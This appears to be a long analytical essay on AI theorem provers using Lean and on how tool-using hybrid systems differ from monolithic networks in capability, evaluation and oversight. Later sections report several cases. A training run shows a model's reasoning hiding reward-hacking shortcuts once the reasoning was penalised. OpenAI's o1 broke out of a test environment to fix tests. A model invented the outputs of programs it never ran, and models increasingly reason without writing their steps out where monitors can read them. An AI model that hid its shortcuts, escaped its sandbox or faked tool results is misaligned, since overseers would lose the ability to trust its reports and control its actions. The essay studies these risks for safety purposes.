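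StepFun, a Chinese AI company, set no fixed limit on the number of calls. Its prover pauses after each draft proof to receive Lean's output, then continues until it gives a final proof. The final proof earns a reward of 1 if Lean accepts it and 0 otherwise. The version with 32 billion weights proved 70.0% of MiniF2F in a single attempt, compared with 63.9% for an earlier prover with 72 billion weights. When StepFun limited each attempt to 4,096 tokens instead of 20,480, the score fell to 58.3%. Long exchanges with Lean evidently helped, but the two provers differ in too many ways to attribute the whole lead to Lean's feedback.

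### Fewer calls, but never none

ByteDance's *Seed-Prover 1.5* (2025) describes a model that proves one lemma (an intermediate result) at a time. The software stores every lemma that Lean accepts so that later steps can use it. The model can also run Python and search Mathlib, the main library of mathematics written in Lean. Each attempt can include up to 28 tool calls. A complete proof that Lean accepts earns a reward of 1, and anything else earns −1.

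During reinforcement learning, the success rate on the training problems rose from about 50% to nearly 90%, while the average number of calls fell from about 15 to 10. The prover may have learned to predict some of the errors Lean would report, which would be partial absorption, or it may have become better at proving theorems. Without a control, these figures can't distinguish the two.

Later versions also made fewer Mathlib searches while their scores kept improving. ByteDance's researchers think the model internalised knowledge from the search results. This is plausible because the search tool used a fixed edition of Mathlib, and a model can memorise the theorems it uses most often.

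The prover can't stop calling Lean altogether, however well it learns to predict Lean's output, because an attempt succeeds only when Lean accepts the final theorem.

Later systems keep this arrangement. In *OProver* (2026), each round of proving starts from the theorem, the last failed attempt, Lean's feedback on it and similar proofs that Lean has already accepted. The system adds new ones to its collection of accepted proofs and trains on them. *LongCat-Flash-Prover* (2026) uses two versions of its prompt, one that offers the Lean compiler as a tool and one that only asks for a proof.

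*Learning Lean Feedback for Efficient Proof-Candidate Evaluation on GPUs* (2026) deliberately trains models to predict which messages Lean would return and where in the proof they would appear. The researchers use these predictions in the reward for training provers. This could replace many runs of Lean, but a prediction that Lean would accept a proof doesn't guarantee that the proof is valid.

### Finding proofs without a proof checker

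*DeepSeekMath-V2* (2025) presents a model that writes proofs in ordinary language and judges them itself. DeepSeek's researchers first trained a verifier, a language model that looks for faults in a proof. The verifier sometimes invented faults, so they added a second check, called meta-verification, to test whether the reported faults were real. They then rewarded the proof-writing model for proofs that the verifier rated highly, and for finding and fixing its own mistakes before submitting a proof. As the proofs became harder to judge, the researchers used more computation to verify them and trained a better verifier on the results, without human graders.

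According to ByteDance's researchers, this model got a near-perfect score on the 2024 Putnam, an American university competition. Google DeepMind's AlphaProof, which works in Lean, solved only 56% of PutnamBench, a set of 660 formalised Putnam problems that are easier on average. It used about 500 days of computation on one Google AI chip per problem. At the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, experimental models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each solved five of the six problems with proofs in ordinary language. Seed-Prover 1.5 later solved five too, four in Lean and one with a separate geometry program.

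A model can find competition-level proofs without calling an exact checker, and DeepSeek's results show that the training reward can come from a learned verifier. For a time, writing in Lean was a handicap on difficult problems, because the model had to find an argument and also express every detail of it in a form that Lean accepts.

Seed-Prover 1.5 reduces this handicap by finding much of the argument in ordinary language:

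1. One model writes a proof in ordinary language.
2. A second model turns it into a Lean outline, which states the lemmas but leaves their proofs blank.
3. The prover tries to prove or disprove each lemma in Lean.
4. If a lemma is too hard, the system writes an ordinary-language proof of that lemma and splits it up in the same way. If a lemma is false, the second model revises the outline.

The prover alone solved 359 of the 660 PutnamBench problems (54%), and the whole system solved 580 (88%). Some of the difference comes from extra computation, since the system could search for many hours. When training the model that writes outlines, the researchers also used the ordinary-language model to reject false lemmas, because this took less computation than disproving them in Lean.

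### Lean in the discoveries of 2026

By autumn 2026, AI systems were proving famous open conjectures and releasing Lean versions of the proofs. One of these conjectures was VP ≠ VNP, which concerns two quantities computed from a square table of numbers, the determinant and the permanent. Both are sums of the same products and differ only in their plus and minus signs (Naru News, *What is the VP ≠ VNP conjecture*, 2026). There is a fast method for computing the determinant, but in 1979 Leslie Valiant conjectured that no small circuit of additions and multiplications can compute the permanent.

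*Claude Claims a Proof of VP ≠ VNP, Valiant's 47-Year-Old Conjecture* (Faisal, 2026) reports that an internal version of Anthropic's Claude found a proof, wrote a 70-page paper about it and produced about 73,000 lines of Lean. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 reports that OpenAI released its own proof less than four hours later, with about 440,000 lines of Lean (*黎曼猜想之后，代数版P≠NP证明了*, 2026).

The polynomial Hirsch conjecture is about polytopes, which are shapes with flat sides in any number of dimensions. The original Hirsch conjecture held that you can always walk from one corner to another along at most n − d edges, where n is the number of sides and d the number of dimensions. Francisco Santos disproved this in 2010 with a polytope that needs 1.05 times as many (Huiberts, *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!*). The weaker polynomial version held that some fixed polynomial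 in n and d limits the number of edges needed. Kalai (2026), who led an open online collaboration on the problem in 2010, describes OpenAI's disproof in *The Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture Is False*. The disproof uses polytopes that require walks eventually longer than any such polynomial allows.

Lean's acceptance of these proofs doesn't show that the models used Lean to find them. The evidence about the search itself varies:

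- For an earlier group of results, OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* makes the division of labour fairly clear. OpenAI's system generated the mathematical arguments, and its staff helped to formalise them in Lean.
- For VP ≠ VNP, 张 (2026), in *两大AI公司同日公布“VP≠VNP”问题证明*, a report in China's *Science and Technology Daily*, describes Claude as giving the proof, writing the paper and converting the proof into Lean. This suggests that the full Lean version came afterwards, though Claude could have tested parts of the argument in Lean along the way.
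- For the Hirsch disproof, Lean's role in the search is unknown. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI's AI Disproves the Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture in a 57-Page Preprint*, notes that OpenAI has not disclosed what it asked the model to do, how much computation the model used or how much people guided it.

*OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), an index of results from an unreleased OpenAI model, gives further evidence that a model can make discoveries without first completing a Lean proof. In October 2026, only some of the results had Lean versions, and OpenAI warned that some of the others "could have issues". The model may still have called Lean for smaller steps.

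On November 20, 2026, the mathematician Levent Alpöge released an AI-written proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 that is closely tied to the distribution of prime numbers. The proof is a Lean library of 17 million lines. Writing that much valid Lean almost certainly required running Lean's proof checker again and again, but the checker may or may not have helped to find the main ideas.

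### Why a checker outlasts its use in discovery

Checking the library by computer took less than a day, whereas reading it at one line per second would take more than six months without a break. On the day of the release, Sutherland (2026) recorded in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that all 175,187 files of the library had compiled without errors and that a separately written checker had accepted the complete exported proof in under 28 minutes. Sutherland ran these checks with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, but nobody had to rely on that one run, because by the next day dozens of people had compiled the library themselves and obtained the same exported proof.

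A proof checker can remain valuable after models no longer need it to find proofs. A mathematician who doubts a model's proof has little reason to trust the same model's opinion of it, and a second language model may make the same mistakes. Whether Lean accepts a proof doesn't depend on who wrote it or how, and anyone with the files and enough computing power can repeat the check.

Better models may make proof checkers even more important, because such models can write proofs that are too long or too numerous for people to read. Two days after Anthropic released its proof of VP ≠ VNP, Lean had already checked every step, but no mathematician had yet checked all of it by hand.

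### Whether the theorem is the one people meant

Lean can check whether a proof establishes a formal statement, but not whether that statement matches what people meant. The interpreter in the necklace problem had the same limitation.

Some mismatches come from the way Lean handles undefined operations. Division by zero has no value in ordinary mathematics, but Lean gives every such operation a default, or "junk", value. In Lean, 1/0 is 0, the real square root of a negative number is 0, and 2 − 3 is 0 if the numbers are natural numbers (0, 1, 2 and so on). This causes no contradiction, but it changes what some formulas mean:

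- "There is a real number x for which 1/x = 0" is false in ordinary mathematics. In Lean it is true, because x can be 0.
- "For all natural numbers a and b, (a − b) + b = a" looks harmless. In Lean it is false, because (2 − 3) + 3 is 3.

A prover rewarded whenever Lean accepts its proof gets the full reward for proving the first statement, even if its writer forgot about zero. ByteDance's researchers therefore gave the model that judges lemmas a list of junk values to look for.

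Ordinary translation mistakes are also common. StepFun used a language model to translate problems into Lean and found statements that were true by definition, conclusions that had nothing to do with the problem, and contradictory assumptions, from which a prover can derive any conclusion. When ByteDance's researchers tried Seed-Prover 1.5 on problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, some accepted proofs were of trivial or simplified versions because the formal statements were wrong. The researchers left these out of the 15 problems they listed as solved.

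A formal statement may also cover only part of a result. In December 2026, OpenAI released six papers on the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture, which is that any space with the topology of the four-dimensional sphere also has the same smooth structure. According to GeekRadar's *OpenAI’s four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere* (2026), Lean accepted a proof that one counterexample exists, which is enough to disprove the conjecture. The papers also conclude that there are infinitely many counterexamples, but Lean's acceptance of the first theorem does not guarantee the second.

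The Riemann hypothesis shows how to deal with the problem when a result matters enough. In Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), the people who maintain and use Lean certified the proof on four grounds:

1. The formal statement is right. It was already part of Mathlib, where experts in Lean and number theory had examined it carefully.
2. The library compiles without errors.
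3. The library proves that exact statement. Volunteers put the statement in a separate file that depends only on Mathlib, and two independent tools confirmed that it matches the theorem in Alpöge's library.
4. Several proof checkers accept the exported proof.

Sutherland also confirmed that the main theorems depend only on Lean's three standard axioms, the basic assumptions Lean accepts without proof. This means the library does not assume anything it should have proved.

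People still have to do the first step, but it is much less work than reading the proof, since they only have to understand the statement and the definitions it uses. It was especially easy here because the statement existed before the proof and didn't come from Alpöge's library. When a model proves a new theorem and also writes the formal statement and definitions, someone has to examine those afterwards.

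### Faults in the checker itself

A checker is a program, so it can have bugs. Breitner, who works on Lean, writes that people had found very few serious bugs in its kernel over many years. In 2026, AI models became very good at finding bugs, and reports of bugs in Lean's kernel, other Lean checkers and other proof assistants briefly spiked. Some people worried that an AI agent might exploit such a bug instead of finding a real proof. As of December 2026, Breitner had not seen an agent try this without being asked.

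One defence is to use many checkers, because a fault in one is unlikely to be in all the others. A public collection of checkers for Lean now has 36. Another defence is to prove mathematically that a checker accepts only valid proofs. Breitner had just created such a checker, con-leche, when Alpöge released the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, and con-leche was among the checkers that accepted it.

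## Whether relying on a tool limits what the whole system can do

Whether hybrid and monolithic systems differ in risk depends on the specific risk question. For example, a model that uses a calculator (a hybrid system) and a network that does long multiplication in its weights (a monolithic one) may both be able to multiply two 20-digit numbers, but an operator can stop the multiplication by deleting one program only in the hybrid system. When people ask about risk, they usually want to know how much harm a system could do if nobody interfered with it.

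### Two sealed boxes

Imagine two sealed boxes that answer questions. The hybrid box holds a language model and a Python interpreter, which the model has learned to call. The monolithic box holds a single network that reproduces the interpreter in its weights. For any question, both boxes give the same answers with the same probabilities and take equally long.

The monolithic box is partly realistic, since the transformer that Tzamos described runs C programs for millions of steps in seconds. But an ordinary language model would probably be slower than a system that calls an interpreter. Writing out 10 million checks at ten tokens each and 100 tokens per second would take it more than 11 days, while an interpreter finishes the same job in seconds. Two such systems would be distinguishable for any risk in which speed matters.

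If a risk question depends only on what comes out of the slot, it must have the same answer for both boxes, simply because of how they are defined. The thought experiment therefore can't prove that real hybrids are as dangerous as real monolithic systems. It takes an argument about real systems to do that, and it goes like this:

1. The harm a system can do depends on what the whole system can do, wherever each skill sits.
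2. Training gives the model the decision of when to call the interpreter, so no person has to run it.
3. Interpreters and calculators are free and widely available.
4. So if the weights lack a skill that an interpreter supplies, this does not limit the system, and the two boxes are equally dangerous.

If the argument is right, experiments in which language models fail to verify their own work give little reassurance about systems that include a verifier.

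Eric Drexler, then a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, points out in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) that astronomers can treat the Earth as a single point when they calculate orbits, but that this leaves out nearly everything that matters to people living on it. Similarly, treating a system as a sealed box works well for asking what it can produce, but poorly for asking what people could do with its parts.

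### How much a tool adds to a model

In *AI safety is not a model property*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make the best-known case for judging whole systems. They argue that a model's safety depends largely on where and how people use it. For example, a phishing email may only mention an urgent deadline and ask the reader to open a link. The malicious part is the web page behind the link, which the model never sees. To avoid ever writing such an email, the model would have to refuse to write emails at all.

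Their essay is mainly about misuse. They think the argument is weaker for accidents, and they make an exception for content that is harmful whatever anyone does with it, such as sexual images of children. O'Keefe (2024) replied in *AI safety is sometimes a model property* that some safeguards belong in the model and others in the system around it, and that it is unhelpful to rule out either kind entirely. That disagreement is about where to put safeguards, and it doesn't change the fact that a criminal who gets the same answers from both boxes gets the same help.

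The effect of a tool on the whole system can be large. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, expressed it as a compute-equivalent gain. They took a model's score with a tool and estimated how much training computation a similar model would need to reach that score without the tool:

compute-equivalent gain = training compute needed without the tool ÷ training compute of the model with the tool

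Toolformer, a 2023 model that learned to call a calculator and four other tools, took about 1.5 × 10²² operations to train. It beat GPT-3 on arithmetic, although GPT-3 took about 3.1 × 10²³ operations, roughly 20 times as many. On arithmetic, learning to use tools therefore helped more than increasing training computation about 20-fold would have. The table shows this and other estimates, with the computation spent on fine-tuning each model as a share of that used in its original training.

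| Addition | Test | Compute-equivalent gain | Cost of fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toolformer's five tools | Facts, arithmetic and dates | More than 20 | About 0.1% |
| Toolformer's five tools | General question answering | More than 7 | About 0.1% |
| Toolformer's five tools | Translation | None | About 0.1% |
| WebGPT's web browser | Questions with long answers | About 13 | About 0.01% |
| Automatic retrieval of similar text | Predicting text, best of four datasets | 43 | Under 3.3% |

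Toolformer lost most of its skill at arithmetic without its calculator, so someone who tested only the model's weights would have missed an advantage equal to training with 20 times as much compute.

The figures are rough. Davidson and colleagues ran no experiments of their own, and Toolformer and GPT-3 belong to different model families. The WebGPT figure comes from comparing a small set of human demonstrations with one eight times larger, so it does not measure what the browser alone adds. A high figure can also mean that extra training hardly helps on that test. The measure has no meaning for tasks that no language model can do without the tool, however much training it gets, and losing the tool would limit the system most on those tasks.

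Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of relying on language models alone, also considers the whole system. In *The biggest advance in AI since the LLM*, he describes Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code as neurosymbolic, meaning that it combines a neural network with programs that follow explicit rules. He bases this on its leaked source code. The file at the centre of the program is 3,167 lines long, and much of it is one big set of if-then rules with 486 branch points. Marcus also counts models with a code interpreter as neurosymbolic, because a symbolic program does an important part of the work when they run code.

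Marcus concludes that Claude Code is better because it is a hybrid, not because of scaling, but the leak can't establish this. It shows that Anthropic wrote a lot of ordinary code around the model. Measuring how much that code contributes would require running it with weaker and stronger models and comparing the results. The leaked file also differs in kind from an interpreter that the model can call, because the surrounding software runs whether or not the model calls it.

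Other prominent researchers expect hybrids to fall behind purely neural systems. According to Scientific American, the Turing Award winner Richard Sutton thinks that adding a "symbolic, more manually crafted element is probably a mistake", and Yann LeCun has called neurosymbolic approaches "incompatible" with the way neural networks learn. Sutton's objection seems weaker against the tool calls in ReTool or ToRL, because reinforcement learning, rather than handwritten rules, shaped when those models make calls. This dispute is about which kind of system will progress faster. If Marcus is right that the leading products are already hybrids, then those products don't have the same limits as a language model by itself.

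### Leaving the calls to the model

Real models are worse at using their tools than the model in the hybrid box. They call tools needlessly on easy problems, often don't call them on hard ones, and sometimes ignore a correct result. This makes a real hybrid less capable than its two parts could be together.

This limit is weak, though, because these faults lower the success rate without making success impossible. If a model makes the right call and follows the result in 60% of its attempts, it will do so at least once in three independent attempts 94% of the time. A person or program must still pick out the good attempt, which is easy if an exact checker can test the answer. The model also does not have to decide when to call a checker. In LLM-Modulo, the surrounding software runs the checkers on every plan. Training a model to make its own calls mainly saves people from designing that procedure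 for each task.

The writer Gwern Branwen explains why developers would want to hand over such decisions. The argument concerns "tool AI", meaning an AI that people use as a tool, whether or not it calls tools itself. The usual example, from Holden Karnofsky, is Google Maps, which works out the best route and displays it, and the driver decides what to do. An agent would work out the best action and carry it out.

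Gwern, in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, gives two reasons to expect agents to win. The first is economic. If a person has to approve every decision, the person's share of the time limits how much a faster AI can help:

greatest possible speed-up = 1 ÷ share of the time that the person takes

If approval takes half the time, even an infinitely fast AI only doubles the overall speed. The same limit would apply if a person had to run every calculation and type in the result. The faster the model became, the more its developers would gain by letting it call a calculator directly.

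The other reason is that agents should give better answers. An agent can choose what data to look at, how long to compute, and when to use outside software, a database or the internet. If none of this helps, it can just answer, which is all a tool AI does. In Gwern's view, an agent can therefore always match a tool AI and will often beat it.

Gwern adds the condition that the agent must have enough experience to learn when acting doesn't help, so the argument is about what good training can achieve. An extra option can make a model worse if it hasn't been trained to use it. Cheng and colleagues found that access to an interpreter lowered their models' scores on a hard test before the models had practised with it.

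*Aren't AIs just tools?*, a page accompanying the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, similarly predicts that AIs will tend to behave more like agents as developers train them to be more effective. It adds that companies are aiming for this because their customers want it.

In Drexler's model of comprehensive AI services, advanced AI consists of many systems that each do a bounded task, such as translating a text or designing a part. Other services combine their work, and some develop new services. Together they could do anything a single general agent could, so Drexler sees little practical reason to build one.

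A model that calls an interpreter partly fits Drexler's account and partly fits Gwern's. The interpreter is a narrow component with one job, like Drexler's services, and Drexler expected in 2019 that neural networks would learn to use conventional programs for physics, images and symbolic mathematics. But the model decides when to use the interpreter, which is the kind of action Gwern had in mind. The existence of such models therefore doesn't settle whether general agents will replace bounded services.

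Drexler also predicted that, under the right training pressures, a system with access to an efficient outside resource will not develop the same ability in its own weights. The experiments on absorption mostly support this, since ordinary training with tools produced little of it. But developers can change the pressures, as Cui and colleagues did when they gradually withdrew their tools.

Drexler does not treat this division of labour as a limit on harm. *Reframing Superintelligence* warns that criminals could use advanced services, that people could use them to build dangerous agents, and that services working together might start to behave like an agent without anyone intending it. For Drexler, the advantage of separate components is that people can test and control them. This does not establish what the whole system could do without that testing and control.

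### Common tools and scarce tools

The argument about the two boxes relies on the tool being common, meaning that anyone with the model can easily get the tool too. Calculators, Python interpreters and Lean are all common. If a company offered its model without an interpreter, a user could run the model's programs on a laptop and paste the results into the conversation. This would be slower, but for a few calls it would make little difference.

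A tool is scarce if using it takes permission, a lot of money or special equipment. Davidson and colleagues describe a chemistry system from 2023 in which GPT-4 searched the web, read equipment manuals and wrote code for a liquid-handling robot. From a short instruction, such as "synthesise ibuprofen", the system could work out a procedure, and it made several substances. Without the robot and chemicals, or a person to do the laboratory work, the same model can only write about chemistry.

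Narayanan and Kapoor make the same point about biological weapons. They argue that the information is already on the internet, and that the hard parts include getting materials and equipment and doing the laboratory work. AI might help with some of that work too, so they want studies to measure this help. But if a would-be attacker lacks a laboratory, neither sealed box supplies one. The two boxes then pose the same risk, and both are less dangerous than the biological information they contain might suggest.

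Hybrid and monolithic systems can also differ when the tool is scarce. Suppose a thief copies only a model's weights. The table compares the results in two cases, one where the original system relied on an outside tool and one where its developers had trained the model to do the tool's work itself.

| Tool | Thief copies a model that called the tool | Thief copies a model that absorbed the tool |
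|---|---|---|
| Python interpreter | Can download another one | Has its abilities already |
| Private simulator | Must steal or rebuild it | Has a copy, perhaps an imperfect one |
| Restricted database | Lacks the data | Has whatever the model memorised |
| Laboratory | Needs equipment and supplies | Has predictions of results, but still can't make anything |

Whether a stolen model has absorbed its tool hardly matters for the interpreter, but it matters a lot for the simulator and the database, because absorption puts something scarce into a file that anyone can copy. A developer who trains a model to predict a private simulator's results may save money on running the simulator, but loses the protection of keeping it separate.

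Relying on a tool may not limit a system for long if the model can build its own version. A capable model with an ordinary interpreter might write a replacement for a simulator that only solves well-known equations. Replacing a simulator that depends on years of unpublished measurements would be much harder. Drexler notes that inference can extend the information a system has, but only within limits. For example, no system could work out a Wikipedia article if it knew physics but no language.

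### Plans that no exact checker can test

Exact checkers exist for arithmetic, many properties of programs and formal proofs, but not for most real-world plans. A program can confirm that a travel plan stays within a budget, but not that a business will succeed or that a negotiator will accept an offer. Someone could write rules for how the negotiator behaves and check the plan against them, but the check would be only as accurate as the rules.

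People worry about an AI with the general competence to carry out almost any plan in the world. Adding an interpreter to a model does not show that it has this competence, and neither would reproducing the interpreter in a network's weights. The two systems might be equally dangerous because both lack it.

The sceptics' case is stronger here than it is for mathematics, but a plan can still succeed without a checker. People start companies and win negotiations without proof that their plans will work. An agent can also try something, see what happens and try again, which Gwern considers one of the main advantages of agents over systems that only learn from fixed data. This works best when attempts take few resources and failures do little damage to later attempts, and badly when a plan has only one chance or would alert everyone if it failed.

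Many harmful plans include steps that a program can test and steps that it can't. Narayanan and Kapoor give the example of an automated cyberattack that scans social media, writes a phishing email, takes over an account, extracts information and hides the traces. Software can detect at once whether a login worked, but it can't determine in advance whether a particular person will believe the email. However, the attacker can send thousands of emails and needs only a few people to believe them. So an agent may not need a checker for the uncertain step if it can repeat that step often enough.

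Marcus doesn't think hybrids have solved general competence either. In *Even more good news for the future of neurosymbolic AI*, he calls them a stronger starting point than language models alone, but adds that Claude Code still makes plenty of mistakes and can't be trusted. A high AIME score with an interpreter is evidence that a system can solve problems with checkable answers, but much weaker evidence that it can plan well when the results depend on other people.

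### Tools that act

The hybrid may be the more dangerous system in one respect. A calculator can only return a number, but a code interpreter can also delete files, send messages and operate other machines if the computer it runs on allows this. Even Lean needs care, because it is a programming language as well as a proof checker. The sealed-box comparison leaves out this difference because it assumes that only answers get out of either box.

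Suppose someone now connects the hybrid box to the internet, and the model writes a short program that sends an email. The interpreter runs the program and the email goes out. If the network in the monolithic box works through the same program in its weights, it can correctly predict that the program would report success, but it sends no email. A network that absorbs an interpreter learns to reproduce its calculations but does not gain the interpreter's access to files and networks.

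The monolithic system could act as freely as the hybrid if its developers gave it a separate way to send emails. They would have to do this deliberately, whereas an interpreter installed for calculations may come with such access. Code can clearly act on the world, since the programs that the chemistry system wrote moved real liquids.

A model can also use its access in ways nobody asked for. *Aren't AIs just tools?* describes a case in which OpenAI's o1 broke out of its test environment to fix broken tests. In this case, the dangerous ability came from what the model's commands could reach. Neither a calculator nor better built-in arithmetic would have given it that access.

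A system that can't act directly can still cause harm through its answers. Google Maps controls no cars, but Gwern points out that its answers can change traffic across a whole city because so many drivers follow them. A person can also run a program the monolithic system wrote, or carry out a plan it suggested. The hybrid's extra danger is greatest when it can act quickly and without anyone watching. Running the interpreter in a sandbox with no network access removes most of this danger while keeping the benefit for calculations.

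### Testing models with their tools

If a tool can greatly change what a system can do, a safety test of the model alone may badly underestimate the system's capabilities. Davidson and colleagues therefore recommended in 2023 that evaluators look for dangerous capabilities using the best available tools, prompts and surrounding software. Even then, evaluators should treat the result as a lower bound, because someone may later find a better way to use the model.

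They suggest a safety buffer to allow for such improvements, so that protective measures start before a model reaches a dangerous level. Their example is Anthropic's 2023 policy, which counted a task as passed if the model succeeded 10% of the time and treated the threshold as reached if the model passed at least half of the tasks.

A checker can make a model more dangerous even if the model never calls it, because an attacker can run the model repeatedly and use the checker to find an attempt that worked. For example, a model that succeeds 10% of the time has an 88% chance of succeeding at least once in 20 independent attempts. If the attacker has an exact checker, a 10% success rate is therefore enough to be useful.

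Some rules now require developers to consider tools. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) has a chapter on safety and security, which the Commission says concerns only the few companies whose models are advanced enough to count as posing systemic risk under the EU's AI Act. Signing the code is voluntary and gives companies a way to show that they comply with the law.

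The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) describes what the code requires of signatories and compares it with what eight developers do. Signatories must use at least state-of-the-art methods of elicitation (bringing out what a model can really do). The code's examples include tools, surrounding software, fine-tuning, better prompts and more computation during the test. The methods must match both the abilities of people who might misuse the model and how the company expects people to use it.

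An evaluator has to decide who the likely attacker is before choosing the tools for a test, because some tools are common and others are scarce. Any likely attacker has a Python interpreter, so the evaluator would learn little about misuse from a test without one. Very few attackers have a well-equipped laboratory, so a test that supplied one would show what a government or a large company could do but would overstate the risk from a lone criminal.

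Giving a model more tools doesn't always make a test more cautious, because an unfamiliar tool can distract the model. Evaluators can be more cautious by testing with and without tools and using the higher score. If the model has had no practice with a tool that attackers could easily train it to use, evaluators should fine-tune it on that tool before testing. Davidson and colleagues found that such training typically costs less than 1% as much as the original training, so many more people can afford it than can afford to build a leading model.

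The low cost also creates a problem for rules that depend on the size of a training run. A regulator who monitors large purchases of AI chips might notice a company training a new model, but probably not someone teaching an existing model to use a new tool. Davidson and colleagues therefore want regulation to cover later improvements and the use of models as well as their original training. They add that developers who watch how customers use their models, and can stop risky uses, may need a smaller safety buffer. That option works only while the developer controls access, because people who can download the weights can add any common tool without the developer knowing.

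## What people can see, restrict and rely on when the checker stays outside

From the outside, nobody can tell the hybrid box from the monolithic one, because both give the same answers at the same speed. An operator who opens them finds a cable only in the hybrid one, connecting the model to its Python interpreter. The operator can read what passes along the cable, unplug it, connect a better program, or move the model to another building and leave the interpreter behind.

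### Reading the traffic

To calculate 127 × 82 in a hybrid system, the model writes a line of code and the external interpreter returns 10,414. The software connecting them can store both, along with the time and any error message. The model controls only the part of this record that it writes.

A model that calculates without an external checker leaves no separate record of the calculation. If it multiplies in a single pass, it writes only the answer. If it writes out its working, the same weights produce both the working and the answer, and the working can describe a calculation that never took place. In tests without an interpreter, one of Cheng and colleagues' fine-tuned models wrote programs and invented their outputs. An overseer therefore needs the sandbox's log, because the model's text may include calls that never reached an interpreter.

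The log also has to cover the whole session. In Cheng and colleagues' sandbox, variables and imported code stay in memory between calls. If a call only prints a variable named "total", a reader needs the earlier call that calculated it to understand the result.

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) treats such records as a main source of evidence. Its *Technical primer* (2026) defines monitorability as how well people can tell what an AI system is doing, and whether it is working as intended, from its actions, its outputs and other evidence. The monitor is now often another language model. It reviews an agent's tool calls and outputs, the agent's written reasoning, or both, according to *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026). A calculation inside the weights produces no tool calls, so the monitor has to rely on the written reasoning.

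Models also need to write less of that reasoning than they used to. 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, in AISI's tests, solved mathematics problems without written working that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. For the models AISI had tested before, the limit was about 6 minutes. (Both times are estimates of how hard the problems are.)

Models will probably keep getting better at reasoning without writing. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) found that models that predict text better also reason better without writing, and that some architecture changes have the same effect. Slashdot's *OpenAI's New Reasoning Technique Alarms AI Safety Experts* (2026) cites a press report that Astra uses one such change, recurrent depth. The term usually means running the input through the same layers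 several times before writing the next token, which lets the model take more steps that build on one another.

An overseer can read more of the work of a hybrid, which calls an external checker, than of a network that does everything internally. This difference grows as networks do more work without writing it out. But a hybrid's model may also solve a problem in its weights without querying the checker, which leaves the log empty.

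### What a log of calls leaves out

A log can also contain many calls that contributed nothing. *With Tools or Because of Tools?* (Guo, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that was asked what a glove in a photograph was made of. Before answering, it wrote and ran a Python program that only reloaded and displayed the photograph, without cropping or enlarging it. A model with no tools answered correctly on its first try.

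Such calls are common, at least for models that work with images. In *ToolGate*, Liu, Song and colleagues (2026) asked a Qwen3-VL model for its best answer immediately before and after each of 15,782 tool calls. The call turned a wrong answer into a right one in 11.8% of cases and a right answer into a wrong one in 9.9%. In the other 78.3%, the answer did not change. Some of those calls may have helped later, but an overseer who assumes that each logged call contributed to the answer will usually be wrong.

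The result of a call may even affect the answer less than the act of calling. Guo and colleagues edited finished attempts by a model called DeepEyesV2 before it gave its answer. They either kept the model's code and blanked out the result, or kept the result and removed the code. On questions about everyday scenes, blanking out the result left the answer's correctness unchanged 90.0% of the time. Removing the code left it unchanged only 82.8% of the time, no higher than when the prompt banned code altogether. For a second model, Thyme, correctness was unchanged about 99% of the time with either edit.

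A log of tool calls also leaves out the reasoning that comes before the first call. Su, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, found that most of the models they tested wrote their longest stretch of reasoning before that call, and often used the tool to confirm what they had already worked out. The model may therefore have chosen its method and its answer before it sends anything to the interpreter.

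A model may settle on an answer or a tool call before it writes any reasoning. *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* found that a probe, a small classifier that reads a model's internal state, could recover the final answer before the written reasoning began. When the researchers pushed that internal state toward a wrong answer, the model sometimes made up false premises to support it. *Therefore I am. I Think* (2026) applies the same idea to the decision to call a tool, and describes visible reasoning that may justify a decision the model has already made.

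These probes also make a computation in the weights partly visible. Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools*, used one to separate tasks that need a tool from tasks that don't, before the model wrote anything. Given one task of each kind, the probe ranked them correctly 89% to 96% of the time across six models. But the researchers had to know what to look for and train a probe to find it. An interpreter's log contains the program itself, so people reading it can also find things they hadn't thought to look for.

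Developers can make the log more informative by rewarding useful calls, as Hou and colleagues did with relevant crops.

Written reasoning can still reveal more than the log does. In *CoT Monitoring*, OpenAI researchers used GPT-4o in 2025 to detect cheating by a model that was learning to program. GPT-4o did much better when it could read the model's reasoning than when it saw only actions and outputs, because the reasoning often stated the plan to cheat outright. A log of calls is therefore a poor substitute for readable reasoning, but it can still be useful when the reasoning is no longer honest.

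### When training penalises the reasoning

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes a small training run in which a model's reasoning stopped being a reliable guide. In this run, which was not part of any released model, a penalty for taking shortcuts had accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning as well. A shortcut is a way of earning the reward without doing the task properly, such as writing a program that recognises the test cases and returns the expected answers.

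Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes figures showing that terms to do with such shortcuts became 61% rarer in the reasoning during training. Yet features of the solutions that tend to accompany shortcuts became 26% more common, and the share of shortcuts that the reasoning never mentioned rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Someone who read only the reasoning would have thought the problem was going away. In a comparable run with the thoughts hidden, mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant, which suggests that the penalty caused the drop in mentions.

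Suppose the model took 100 shortcuts at the start and the true number rose by the same 26%, to 126. It would have left 11 of the first 100 out of its reasoning and 46 of the later 126, so the number that a reader of the reasoning could not catch would have quadrupled. This is only a rough guide, because the 26% measures features of solutions rather than confirmed shortcuts, but nothing in the figures suggests that the model took fewer. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, give the run as an example of why Google does not penalise what its models write in their reasoning.

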